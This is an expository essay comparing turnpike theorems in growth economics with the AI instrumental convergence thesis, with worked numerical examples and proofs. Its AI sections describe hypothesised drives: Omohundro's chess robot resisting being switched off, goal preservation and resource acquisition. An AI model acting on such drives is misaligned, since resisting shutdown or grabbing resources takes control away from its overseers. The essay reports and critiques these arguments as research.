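# Turnpike theorems as an economic analogue of instrumental convergence

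## The two claims being compared

Turnpike theorems are results in mathematical economics about the best way to build up an economy over a long time. Roughly, if the end date is far enough away, the best plan stays close to one growth path for most of the time, almost regardless of which goods the planner wants to hold at the end. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI agents with very different final goals would first seek many of the same means, such as energy, materials and their own survival.

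In both claims, agents with different goals act in much the same way for a long stretch. But economists have been proving turnpike theorems since the early 1960s, each for a carefully specified model, while the claim about instrumental convergence in AI began as an informal argument and was given mathematical versions later.

### Six terms

In economics, a *stock* is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the 100 tonnes of grain in a barn on New Year's Day, and a *flow* is an amount per unit of time, such as the 30 tonnes a village eats in a year. The *horizon* is the length of time a plan covers. The *discount factor*, written β, is the weight an agent gives to a payoff one period later, relative to the same payoff now. With a yearly β of 0.9, 100 dollars next year count for 90 today, and 100 dollars in ten years count for about 35.

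The last two terms describe two kinds of goal, and many agents have both. A *terminal target* is what an agent wants to hold or bring about at the end of its horizon. For example, a shipowner might want forty ships by 2060 and not care what happens in the years before then. A *running objective* is what an agent values in every period along the way, as when a family wants to eat well each year.

A standard planning problem, set out in HET Website's *Optimal Growth*, a page on the history of economic thought, has room for all six. A planner chooses how much people consume at each moment so as to maximise

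$$\int_0^T u(c(t))\, e^{-(\rho-n)t}\, dt, \qquad \text{with } k(T) \ge k_T .$$

Here k is capital per worker, a stock, and c is consumption per worker, a flow; whatever people do not consume adds to capital. T is the horizon. The running objective is the function u, which gives the satisfaction from consumption, and the terminal target is k<sub>T</sub>, the least capital the planner must have at the end. In the exponential discounting term, ρ is the rate at which the planner marks down the future and n is the population growth rate, so over one year β equals e<sup>−(ρ−n)</sup>. The condition on final capital is optional. If the planner instead drops the integral and only maximizes final capital, the problem has only a terminal target.

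### The turnpike claim

The name comes from Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, who in 1958 compared the fastest way for an economy to grow with an American toll motorway. Suppose that minor roads allow 60 kilometres an hour and the motorway 110, and that using the motorway adds 20 kilometres of minor road at each end. The motorway is then faster for any trip longer than 88 kilometres, and the longer the trip, the smaller the share of it spent on the access roads. Two drivers bound for different towns may well share the motorway for hours.

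Growth in an economy corresponds to speed on a turnpike. In *balanced growth*, all stocks rise by the same factor each period, so their proportions stay constant. Certain proportions of goods give the fastest balanced growth when an economy reinvests everything. A planner who wants as many houses as possible in forty years should first build goods that help produce other goods and switch to houses late, because houses do little to produce more houses. A planner who wants ships should do much the same until near the end.

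In an invented example, an economy grows by 5 percent a year in the proportions its planner finally wants and by 10 percent in the proportions best for growth. Each switch between the two destroys a fifth of all stocks, so a detour to the faster-growing proportions and back leaves 64 percent. Over five years, stocks grow to 1.03 times their starting level with the detour and 1.28 times without it. At ten years the two plans are nearly level. At thirty, the detour gives 11.2 times the starting stocks and the direct plan 4.3. The switching loss occurs only twice however long the plan runs, while the gain from faster growth compounds.

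*The AI industrial explosion part 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides a less artificial example by modeling a fully automated American economy sector by sector. The fastest-growing mix of sectors in the model is heavy in machinery, metals and construction, and differs from the current American mix. The turnpike theorem implies that, over a long enough horizon, what a planner in this model should build first hardly depends on whether the planner cares about electricity or shoes.

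The economist Emil Panek has published several recent versions of the theorem. In one, Panek (2021) states that almost all optimal growth processes take place arbitrarily close to the turnpike, however far the target is from the starting point. Closeness is measured by angle, so two economies are close if they hold goods in similar proportions, even if one is a hundred times larger. In another paper from the same year, Panek proved a result for an economy whose technology changes with investment. That result holds for any starting state and uses a family of fastest paths (a "multilane" turnpike) instead of a single one.

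Lionel McKenzie's 1976 survey, *Turnpike Theory*, covers several kinds of turnpike theorem. In some, planners start with given stocks, must finish with given stocks, and care about consumption in between. In others, the plans never end, and plans that start from different stocks grow closer over time. All of these theorems describe optimal plans rather than what actual governments or firms do.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

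The AI claim has two main early statements. The first is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The drives include self-improvement, protecting one's goals from change, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

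In *AGI-08 Talk*, the published transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. His example was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so actions that let people switch it off rate very badly against its goal. A capable robot will therefore try to prevent being switched off, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. By the same reasoning, it will seek resources, because space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, including chess.

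Omohundro took part of his argument from economics. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive between them forever, spending fuel and gaining nothing. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove such flaws, and in the limit, he argued, it would behave as a rational economic agent. If he is right, that system would be similar to the planner in a growth model.

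The usual wording of the instrumental convergence thesis comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The paper begins with a companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very capable machine might care only about counting grains of sand or calculating decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis gives an observer some basis for predicting what an agent will do without knowing its final goal. It holds that several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across many different goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those values. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarizes Bostrom as counseling humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means.

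Bostrom proposes five candidates for convergent instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Resources are the closest to what the economists study. He argues that an agent with mature technology could turn basic matter and energy to almost any use, including computers, backup systems and defences. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32, provided that it gave up nothing it cares about to get them.

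He also identifies cases where the reasoning is weaker. A very high discount rate might lead an agent to forgo a technology that takes many resources to develop. An agent that can't expand easily, or that faces rivals of similar power, may find that gathering more resources is not worth the effort. In his account, ordinary discounting does not by itself stop expansion, because it reduces by the same factor both the present value of the resources a probe would collect in a hundred million years and the present value of the resources used to send it. He says an observer can use convergence to predict which means an agent will seek, but not which actions it will take to get them.

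Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the idea in a form closer to the turnpike theorems. Diamonds and paperclips may have nothing in common as end-states, since a diamond need not contain iron. Yet the best way to move energy around for making diamonds is probably also the best way for making paperclips. The entry makes this claim about most goals, not all. For example, someone who treasures a particular oak will not cut it down for timber, even if the timber would serve many other goals.

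A second caution in the same entry is that agents won't necessarily choose a means just because it helps. A 20,000-dollar plane ticket would help a traveller reach San Francisco, but nobody should predict that travellers will buy it when a 400-dollar ticket would do as well. To show that agents will converge on a means, one must show that there is no better alternative for most of the goals in question, not just that the means is better than doing nothing. Bostrom's wording requires only that the means raise the chances of success. A turnpike theorem meets the stricter standard within its model, because it describes the best plans.

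Bostrom's sentence also contains a step that deserves separate treatment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits it into two claims:

- *Goal Realization*: several values would increase the chances that an agent achieves its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such values.

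Bostrom holds that the first claim implies the second. Thorstad, a critic of arguments for existential risk from AI, thinks the second is much harder to show. He observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one of them. Many arguments for the step from the first claim to the second also assume that AI systems have goals and optimise for them, which may not be obvious. Thorstad adds that even Goal Pursuit does not specify *how much* power an agent would seek, which arguments about human disempowerment need to establish.

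Economists rule out this gap by assumption in a growth model. The planner has one objective, which includes everything the planner cares about, and carries out the best plan for it. A turnpike theorem can therefore be evidence about which means serve many goals, but it is evidence about what an AI system will do only to the extent that the system resembles the planner.

### The link already in print, and five questions

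The well-known AI paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) mentions the two ideas together. It proves theorems about when most reward functions favour keeping options open. Its related work section gives examples of earlier research on convergence. For economics, it cites McKenzie's 1976 survey of turnpike theory, which "studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal", but does not discuss the theory further. The next examples are convergent evolution in biology, such as the separate origins of flight, and the edge detectors that computer vision networks reliably learn.

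The sentence is fair as a pointer, but it doesn't specify which part of a growth model corresponds to which part of an AI agent's situation, and Turner and colleagues do not use any turnpike theorem in their proofs. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* does use the theorem, but to study how fast an automated economy could grow, and it treats the planner as a device for calculation. No published work appears to compare the two bodies of results in detail, so the comparison here has to be judged on its arguments alone.

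Five questions, put to every result in turn, keep the comparison honest.

1. **What varies between the agents?** Two planners may differ in their terminal targets, their running objectives, their discount factors or their starting stocks. A proof that lets one of these vary establishes nothing about the other three.
2. **What stays fixed?** Drivers who meet on the motorway share a road map. Agents in a model may share a technology, a horizon, a set of prices or a set of possible actions, and the convergence may depend on it.
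3. **What do they converge on?** It could be proportions of goods, a level of capital, an investment policy or a single state. It could also be something looser, such as a tendency to choose one kind of action more often than another.
4. **For how long?** "Most of a long horizon" is a different result from "the first move", and a result about a thousand periods may be empty for an agent that plans over ten.
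5. **When do they part?** Drivers bound for different towns leave at different exits. If agents part only near the end, someone watching them early on will have trouble telling their goals apart; if they part at the first step, there was no shared road.

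## An economy that cares only about its final stocks

The first turnpike theorems are about a planner who has a target for the economy's final stocks and no objective for the periods before then. They use a model of the economy that the mathematician John von Neumann published in German in 1937.

### Von Neumann's economy

The economy has a list of goods and a list of production processes. Each process takes one period, using up a fixed bundle of goods at the start and yielding another bundle at the end. Running a process at twice the level doubles both bundles, so two matrices describe the whole technology. The input matrix A gives the amount of each good that each process needs at unit level, and the output matrix B gives the amount that each process makes. If x lists the level at which the planner runs each process, then the economy uses up Ax in a period and has Bx at the end.

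A single process can yield several goods, which lets the model account for wear. A new lathe goes in, and a one-year-old lathe, counted as a different good, comes out along with the product. Labour is also a product, because some processes turn food and housing into work, so people eat but nobody chooses how much. The economy can produce every good on the list, so it has no scarce land or ore.

Suppose that an economy has only two goods, steel and coal. Making a tonne of steel takes 0.4 tonnes of steel and 0.2 of coal, and making a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel and 0.4 of coal. Each process makes one good, so B just has ones on its diagonal, and the input matrix is

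$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To have stocks s next period, the planner needs inputs M·s now. For example, having 100 tonnes of each good next period requires 60 tonnes of each now. Equal stocks of steel and coal can therefore grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, in every period.

Von Neumann looked for activity levels x, prices p and a growth factor g that fit together in the following way:

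$$Bx \ge g\,Ax, \qquad pB \le g\,pA, \qquad pBx > 0 .$$

The first condition means that this period's output covers next period's inputs when every process runs at g times its current level. The second means that no process earns a profit after paying interest at the factor g on its inputs. The third rules out an economy whose whole output is worthless. Together they imply that every process in use breaks even and that the interest rate equals the growth rate. Von Neumann proved that such an equilibrium exists and that its g is the highest factor at which the economy can keep growing with its goods in fixed proportions. Those proportions are called the *von Neumann ray*. In the steel and coal economy, the ray has equal amounts of both goods, and each has a price of 1. A tonne of either costs 0.6 to make, and with interest this becomes 0.6 times g, which equals the price of 1.

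The three conditions include no end date or target, so the ray depends only on the technology. Two planners with the same technology therefore have the same ray, whatever they want.

### From a memorandum to a theorem

Von Neumann's article appeared in English in 1945. It inspired the economist Paul Samuelson to write his first turnpike paper, as Chu recounts in *Samuelson Turnpike and Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s* (2021). That paper, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, was not published until 1966. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, date it to June 29, 1949. In their account, Samuelson wanted to connect von Neumann's balanced growth, which involves no purpose, with the behaviour of someone who has one. He conjectured that the best plan for getting from given initial stocks to given final stocks stays close to the ray for most of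 a long horizon.

Samuelson used the calculus of variations, the mathematics of finding best paths. Near the ray, the equations for an optimal plan have roots in pairs of opposite sign. One part of the plan's distance from the ray therefore shrinks over time while another part grows, so a plan that must connect two distant dates comes close to the ray in between. Koopmans (1964), in *Economic Growth at a Maximal Rate*, later worked through an economy with two commodities and devoted a section to a "catenary property" of the fastest paths. A catenary is the curve of a chain that hangs from both ends.

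Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow published the idea in their 1958 book, *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*. According to Khan and Piazza, the book does not cite the memorandum, and its index has no entry for "turnpike". The book's proof covered only two sectors and only plans already near the ray, and it had a small gap.

Radner (1961), in *Prices and the Turnpike*, gave the first general proof. His obituary from the Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory, *In Memoriam* (2022), credits him with turning the conjecture into a theorem and lists Nikaido, Morishima, McKenzie and Gale among those who followed his lead. Michio Morishima published a proof in the same journal volume as Radner's, for economies in which each process makes a single good.

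In *Two-sector growth, optimal growth, and the turnpike*, Spear and Young trace how the word "turnpike" broadened from its 1958 meaning. In Samuelson's conjecture, plans cluster in their middle periods. By the 1980s, according to Khan and Piazza, the usual turnpike theorem was about plans that never end. McKenzie also distinguished an early turnpike, in which plans cluster in their first periods. The early turnpike is the closest to instrumental convergence because its planners start from the same stocks and differ only in their targets.

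### Radner's proof

Radner's planner starts with stocks y<sub>0</sub>, which include some of every good, and holds stocks y<sub>T</sub> after T periods. A function U scores the final stocks. If the planner wants two trucks for every trailer, U can count complete sets, so ten trucks and three trailers score 3. U must be homogeneous, which here means twice the stocks score twice as much.

The proof begins by comparing the best plan with a simple one, which is to discard everything that does not fit the von Neumann proportions at the start and let the rest grow. The remaining stocks, y, lie on the ray and grow by the factor g every period, reaching g<sup>T</sup>·y after T periods. Because U is homogeneous, the simple plan scores g<sup>T</sup>·U(y), and the best plan must score at least as much.

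Only relative prices matter in the von Neumann equilibrium, so we can scale all prices up until every bundle of goods has a score no higher than its market value. In the truck-and-trailer example, a trailer price of at least 1 is enough, because there are never more complete sets than trailers. The final score U(y<sub>T</sub>) is then at most p·y<sub>T</sub>, the market value of the final stocks.

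No process yields more than the factor g, so no plan can multiply the market value of its stocks by more than g in any period. Radner also assumed that only the ray's proportions reach g. The value loss is the amount by which any other mix falls short.

A second invented economy, with only machines and fuel, illustrates the loss. It turns *a* units of machines and *b* units of fuel into 2.2√(ab) units of new stock, which the planner can split between machines and fuel at will. It makes 110 units from 50 of each, so g is 1.1. It makes only 88 units from 80 machines and 20 units of fuel, or 20 percent less. The loss is about 2 percent with 60 machines and 40 units of fuel.

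A plan might stray by less and less and never lose much in total, which could be a problem for the proof. Radner's *value loss lemma* deals with this by showing that every mix outside a fixed tolerance loses at least some minimum share of value. The ratio of output value to input value varies continuously over a closed and bounded set, so one of these mixes has the smallest loss. Even that mix multiplies the value by only δ·g, for some number δ below 1. In the machine and fuel economy, if the tolerance is that machines make up between 34 and 66 percent of the stocks, δ is just under 0.95. Each period outside the tolerance therefore permanently reduces the plan's value by at least 5 percent, compared with growth by the factor g.

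Let τ be the number of periods that the best plan spends outside the tolerance. In each of them the value grows by at most δ·g, and in each of the others by at most g. Putting the steps together gives

$$g^T\,U(y) \;\le\; U(y_T) \;\le\; p\cdot y_T \;\le\; \delta^{\tau} g^T\, p\cdot y_0 .$$

The factor g<sup>T</sup> stands at both ends and cancels:

$$\delta^{\tau} \ge \frac{U(y)}{p\cdot y_0}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau \le \frac{\ln\big(U(y)/(p\cdot y_0)\big)}{\ln \delta}.$$

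This limit does not depend on the horizon T. Suppose δ is 0.95 and U(y)/(p·y<sub>0</sub>) is 0.5. Since 0.95<sup>13</sup> is 0.513 and 0.95<sup>14</sup> is 0.488, the best plan spends at most 13 periods away from the ray, whether T is 20 or 2,000. That is up to 65 percent of the plan when T is 20, but less than 1 percent when T is 2,000. The 1958 book had claimed only that the time away becomes a small *fraction* of a long plan, which would still allow the number of periods away to grow without limit as T increases.

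The target affects the bound only through the logarithm of the ratio U(y)/(p·y<sub>0</sub>). Cutting the ratio from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the bound from 13 periods to 58. A tighter tolerance can raise it more, because mixes just outside the tolerance then lose less value and δ is closer to 1. With the ratio at 0.5 and δ at 0.99, the bound is 68 periods, which places no restriction on a fifty-period plan.

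However, the bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a planner starts with 80 machines and 20 units of fuel and wants only machines ten periods later. The planner has to use these lopsided stocks in the first period, which produces 88 units. The best plan is to split these equally between machines and fuel, keep the split equal until the last step, and then make only machines, ending with about 207. Keeping the 80:20 mix until the last step would yield 28. The best plan is outside the tolerance for one period, while the bound allows 31. A planner who wanted only fuel would do exactly the same things until the last step.

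Radner's result also limits how long two planners can differ. Suppose they share a technology and starting stocks but have different targets, and each spends at most 13 periods away from the ray. In a 100-period plan, both are then near the ray at the same time for at least 74 periods.

His theorem doesn't specify which periods are the exceptions, so it doesn't rule out a plan that leaves the turnpike halfway and comes back. In 1964 Hukukane Nikaido proved what he called a strong version of the theorem, in which the exceptions fall only at the beginning and the end. The argument is simple if the ray contains some of every good. Suppose a plan is extremely close to the ray in periods 20 and 40 but strays in between. The planner could instead discard the tiny surplus in period 20, follow the ray exactly, and have more of everything in period 40, so the straying plan was not the best one.

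### Two restrictive conditions

Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, a reprint of the 1961 paper, identifies the theorem's two most restrictive conditions. Preferences over the final stocks must be homogeneous, and the ray must be more profitable than any other direction of growth at the von Neumann prices.

Homogeneity excludes some ordinary goals. The shipowner who wants forty ships by 2060, and has no use for a forty-first, does not have homogeneous preferences. If the economy can build forty ships in fifteen years and the horizon is thirty, the planner can waste a decade and still meet the target. Many plans are then equally good, and most of them are far from the ray. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips has a target of this kind.

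Homogeneity also excludes a planner whose tastes change with wealth, such as one who would want houses from a small economy and yachts from a large one. This exclusion is less serious, because the same chain of inequalities works with a somewhat larger bound if U stays between two fixed multiples of a homogeneous function. The proof requires the score to keep rising roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which it does not do when the target is forty ships.

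Goods that help to produce nothing cause a related difficulty. The fastest-growing economy might contain no paintings, so the lazy plan would end with none and score zero for a planner who wants only paintings. The left side of the chain would then be zero and the bound infinite. The repair is to let the lazy planner leave the ray in the last period and turn the stocks into paintings, and to give paintings a small positive price in the proof. This changes the bound by a constant amount. The theorem therefore still holds for a final good that is useless in production, provided the economy can turn its stocks into that good within a fixed number of periods.

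The second condition, a single most profitable direction, implies the value loss. The proof needs only a weaker condition, that *inputs* in the wrong proportions lose value. It therefore still works in the machine and fuel economy, where equal inputs break even whichever good they are turned into. In the steel and coal economy, however, nothing loses value, so the proof does not apply.

### When no process loses value

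At a price of 1 per tonne for both goods, steel and coal each cost 0.6 per tonne to make. Both processes break even at the interest factor g, and so does every combination of the two. A planner could make only steel this period and the value of the stocks would still grow by a factor of 1/0.6. Since δ is 1 for every mix, the logarithm in Radner's formula is zero and there is no bound.

This case is not unusual. When each industry makes one good by one method and the ray contains every good, every industry is in use and therefore breaks even. Economists since Wassily Leontief have used input-output tables of this form to describe national economies.

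The best plans in the steel and coal economy still approach the ray quickly. Working backwards from the final stocks shows why. A planner who wants to end with 100 tonnes of steel and no coal needs 40 tonnes of steel and 20 of coal one period earlier, and 20 tonnes of steel and 16 of coal the period before that. The table gives the share of steel in the stocks that three different targets require.

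| Periods before the end | Target: steel only | Target: three parts steel, one part coal | Target: coal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 52.8% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 50.3% | 49.4% |

With each step back in time, the distance from a 50 percent share falls to a third. Multiplying by M shrinks the total stock to 0.6 of its size and the difference between steel and coal to 0.2 of its size, so the difference as a share of the total falls to a third. Ten periods before the end, the planner who wants only steel and the planner who wants only coal need stocks that differ in composition by less than 0.002 percentage points.

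Here plans converge on the turnpike because of feasibility. Straying from it early loses no value at the turnpike's prices, but a plan that strays will soon run out of one of its inputs. In the example, if steel makes up 51 percent of the stocks and the planner uses everything, steel's share must be 53 percent in the next period, then 59, 77 and 131, which would require a negative amount of coal. To continue for longer, the planner must discard the surplus.

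With 300 tonnes of steel, 100 tonnes of coal and ten periods to go, a planner who wants only steel should begin by throwing away almost 200 tonnes of it. There isn't enough coal to use that steel with, and the balanced remainder grows into about 33,000 tonnes.

McKenzie (1963), in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*, treated economies like this one. The *von Neumann facet* is the set of all activity mixes that break even at the turnpike's prices, and it forms a flat face of the set of production possibilities. McKenzie's first theorem generalizes Radner's by showing that the best plans approach the facet, because activity mixes off it lose value. His second theorem shows that they also approach the ray itself. In the steel and coal economy, the facet is the entire technology, so the first theorem is trivially true and convergence to the ray depends entirely on the second.

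The second step also assumes that a plan which stays on the facet for a long time gets close to the ray. This assumption fails if we change the example so that a tonne of steel takes 0.6 tonnes of coal and no steel, and a tonne of coal takes 0.6 tonnes of steel and no coal. The ray is still equal amounts of each, and g is still 1/0.6. But a planner who wants only steel at the end needs only coal one period earlier, only steel two periods earlier, and so on back to the start. The required stocks alternate between all steel and all coal, however long the horizon is. A planner who wants only coal needs the other good at every date, so the two planners never need the same stocks, although they share a technology and a ray.

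Even where the assumption holds, the general guarantee on a facet is weaker than Radner's. It allows the best plan to be away from the ray for a small fraction of the horizon, whereas Radner's allows only a fixed number of periods.

Three years later, Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, sharpened the first step for industries that each have a finite number of basic methods. In that case, efficient plans lie *exactly* on the facet for most of the planning period. The proof relies on a second turnpike theorem, about shadow prices. The shadow price of a good is the amount that one more unit of it now would add to the final score. Tsukui proved that these prices are near the von Neumann prices for most of a long plan. Because the number of methods is finite, each one either breaks even at the von Neumann prices or loses by some definite amount. Once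 the shadow prices are close enough to the von Neumann prices, the losing methods also lose at the shadow prices, and the planner stops using them altogether.

The machine and fuel economy has a smooth range of production possibilities instead of a finite menu, but its shadow prices behave in the same way. At the final date, a planner who wants only one of the two goods puts no value on the other. One period earlier, with equal stocks, planners with either goal value a unit of each good at 1.1 units of their final target, so a planner who wants machines and one who wants fuel would have no reason to trade with each other. On the first day, with 80 machines and 20 units of fuel, both value a unit of fuel four times as much as a machine. Early in the plan, a good's value depends on the technology and on which goods are scarce, and hardly at all on the planner's final goal.

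This agreement about prices can occur even without a single ray. In *A Twisted Turnpike*, Keeler (1970) studied economies whose production possibilities change over time, so that no one ray serves for the whole plan. He found that, under suitable conditions on the technology, the range of prices compatible with efficient plans shrinks towards zero. Planners with different targets may therefore still come to agree on how much fuel a machine is worth.

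### Composition and amount

These theorems concern the *composition* of stocks, not their total amount. A planner who destroyed half of each period's output but kept machines and fuel equal would stay on the ray and end up with almost nothing. The best plan avoids such waste because the theorems assume that the planner wants larger final stocks.

Full reinvestment is likewise an assumption. Whatever the economy makes goes back into production, apart from what the planner discards. The planner values only the final stocks, so it never weighs accumulation against anything else. Radner's theorem therefore supports the claim that agents building up stocks for a distant date, with the same technology but different targets, should build up nearly the same mix. Part of the claim about AI agents has this form, as in Arbital's example of diamonds and paperclips. But Omohundro and Bostrom also claim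 that agents with very different goals would want to accumulate resources in the first place, and a model without consumption provides no evidence about that.

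## Agents that value consumption along the way

In 1928, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, posed a more general problem than Radner's later one. Ramsey's agent gets satisfaction from consumption in every period, and it can't invest what it consumes. Building up stocks therefore means consuming less in the meantime, and the model can show how much an agent would accumulate when it also wants to consume.

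### The golden rule

The simplest version has one good, say corn, which people can either eat or plant. A planted stock k yields a harvest f(k) one period later, and nothing is left of the seed, which economists call full depreciation. The agent chooses how much to eat, c, in each period so as to maximise

$$\sum_t \beta^t u(c_t), \qquad \text{with } k_{t+1} = f(k_t) - c_t .$$

This section's worked example uses f(k) = k<sup>1/3</sup>. Eight times as much seed then gives only twice the harvest, because the land is limited.

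Shell (1968), in *Applications of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle to Economics*, introduces the golden rule by supposing that a planner must choose one stock and keep it for ever. People would eat f(k) − k in every period, which is greatest where f′(k) = 1, meaning that the last unit of seed adds one unit to the harvest. In the example this happens at k = (1/3)<sup>3/2</sup>, or 0.192. The harvest is then 0.577, of which people eat 0.385. The economy could sustain a stock as large as 1, but only by replanting the whole harvest.

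An agent that holds more than the golden rule stock forever wastes consumption. For example, an agent that always holds 0.3 consumes 0.369 per period. If it cut its stock to the golden rule level of 0.192, it could consume more in every period: 0.477 in the first and 0.385 in each later one. This is a simple case of the Phelps–Koopmans theorem, which Ray discusses in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*.

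An agent that discounts the future stops earlier. Suppose that it plants one more grain instead of eating it. This costs u′(c<sub>t</sub>) now and yields f′(k<sub>t+1</sub>) grains next period, each worth β·u′(c<sub>t+1</sub>). On the best plan the cost and the gain are equal:

$$u'(c_t) = \beta f'(k_{t+1})\, u'(c_{t+1}) .$$

If consumption is the same in both periods, the two u′ terms cancel and leave

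$$f'(k) = \frac{1}{\beta} .$$

This is the modified golden rule. In the example it gives k = (β/3)<sup>3/2</sup>, so the steady stock is 0.192 at β = 1, 0.178 at β = 0.95 and 0.068 at β = 0.5. Mild impatience lowers steady consumption very little. At β = 0.95 it is only 0.1 percent below the golden rule level, compared with 12 percent at β = 0.5. In Shell's version, which runs in continuous time with a growing population and capital that wears out gradually, the marginal product of capital must equal the sum of the rates of wear, population growth and discounting.

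Ray proves more generally that if an optimal path settles at a constant stock, that stock is no higher than the golden rule, for any continuous utility function that rises with consumption. If several stocks tie for the highest consumption, the upper bound is the smallest of them. The proof uses the argument above, in which an agent with too much seed eats the excess once and is no worse off afterwards.

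The condition "if it settles" is needed because some best paths never do. Ray also constructs an economy with increasing returns over part of its range and an agent who gets almost no satisfaction from consumption below a high level. For any discount factor above about 0.755, some version of this economy has a best plan that alternates forever between two stocks, both above the golden rule, with high consumption every second period. In a one-good economy where each extra unit of consumption adds less satisfaction than the one before, the best path does settle.

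### A finite horizon

Samuelson published a turnpike theorem for Ramsey's problem in 1965. His planner starts with a given capital stock, must leave a given stock at the end, and does not discount. If the horizon is long enough, the best plan stays near the golden rule for most of the time. Samuelson (1970) called such problems "consumption catenary" problems, after the hanging chain. Cass (1966), in *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation*, proved the corresponding theorem for a planner who discounts, with the modified golden rule as the turnpike.

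Suppose that the agent in the corn example has logarithmic utility, so a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to it at any level. It has β = 0.95 and places no value on corn left over at the end. In the last period it eats everything. In the period before, 1 percent more seed would raise the final harvest by a third of a percent, so the agent chooses the share s of its harvest to plant by maximising

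$$\log(1-s) + a \log s, \qquad a = \beta/3 = 0.317 .$$

The best share is a/(1 + a), or 24.1 percent. Working backwards in the same way, with n periods still to come after the present one, the agent should plant the share

$$s_n = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^n} .$$

The saving rate is therefore 0 percent with no periods left, 24.1 percent with one, 29.4 percent with two and 31.0 percent with three. It approaches a, which is 31.7 percent, as the number of periods left rises. An agent with a hundred periods left saves almost exactly the same share as one with ten.

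Two agents with long horizons can also start with very different stocks and soon hold similar ones. If one starts with 0.01 and the other with 1, four periods later they have 0.172 and 0.182. The poorer agent has built up its stock, while the richer one has drawn its stock down.

The table shows the effect of the terminal target by comparing the agent that leaves nothing with another that must leave 0.5, nearly three times the turnpike stock. It gives their stocks near the end of a long plan.

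| Periods before the end | Must leave nothing | Must leave 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.177 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.132 | 0.330 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Five periods before the end, the two stocks differ by less than 2 percent. The agent with the large target doesn't start saving for it early, because a stock above 0.178 returns too little to be worth holding for long. HET Website similarly points out that a plan wastes consumption if it passes its target before the end.

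The shape of the utility function affects how closely the agent keeps to the turnpike. Shell works out the case of linear utility, in which the agent cares only about the discounted total of consumption, however unevenly it is spread over time. The agent saves everything, or nothing, until its stock reaches the modified golden rule, and it stays exactly there until it has to leave for its target. In the corn example, a linear agent with β = 0.95 holds 0.178 until the last harvest of 0.563, then eats all of that harvest, or stores 0.5 of it if it must. With curved utility, the agent spreads the adjustment over several periods and only comes close to the turnpike. Shell shows that even a linear agent adjusts gradually if consumption goods and investment goods come from separate industries that use capital in different proportions.

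Shell also says that any particular terminal target is hard to justify. A planner can't ignore the final stock, because people will go on living after the plan ends, but it isn't clear how much they should inherit. Some economists avoided this difficulty by letting the plan run forever. David Gale defended endless plans as guides to what to do in the very near future and, according to Khan and Piazza, compared them to steering a ship on a long journey. The finite-horizon theorems support this use, because they imply that if the end is far away, a planner who guesses the terminal target badly will still make nearly the right choices now.

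### Many goods without discounting

With one good, the only question is how large the stock should be. In 1965 the economist Hiroshi Atsumi gave the first rigorous turnpike proof for Ramsey's problem with more than one capital good, using a two-good economy. Gale in 1967 and McKenzie in 1968 extended it to any number of goods. Their golden rule is the combination of stocks that gives the highest utility an economy can sustain forever, u*.

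An agent that never discounts and never stops can get infinite total utility from many different plans, so it can't choose among them by comparing their totals. Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker instead compared running totals. A plan is optimal, roughly, if its running total eventually overtakes any rival's and stays ahead.

The proofs use Radner's value loss method, with sums in place of products. There are prices p at which the golden rule is the most profitable way to run the economy for one period, counting utility as part of the profit. Suppose that stocks go from x to y in a period with utility u. Then

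$$u + p\cdot(y - x) \le u^* ,$$

and outside a fixed tolerance around the turnpike the left side falls short by at least some amount δ. If we add this up over T periods, of which τ are outside the tolerance, the total utility of any plan is at most

$$T u^* + p\cdot(k_0 - k_T) - \tau\delta .$$

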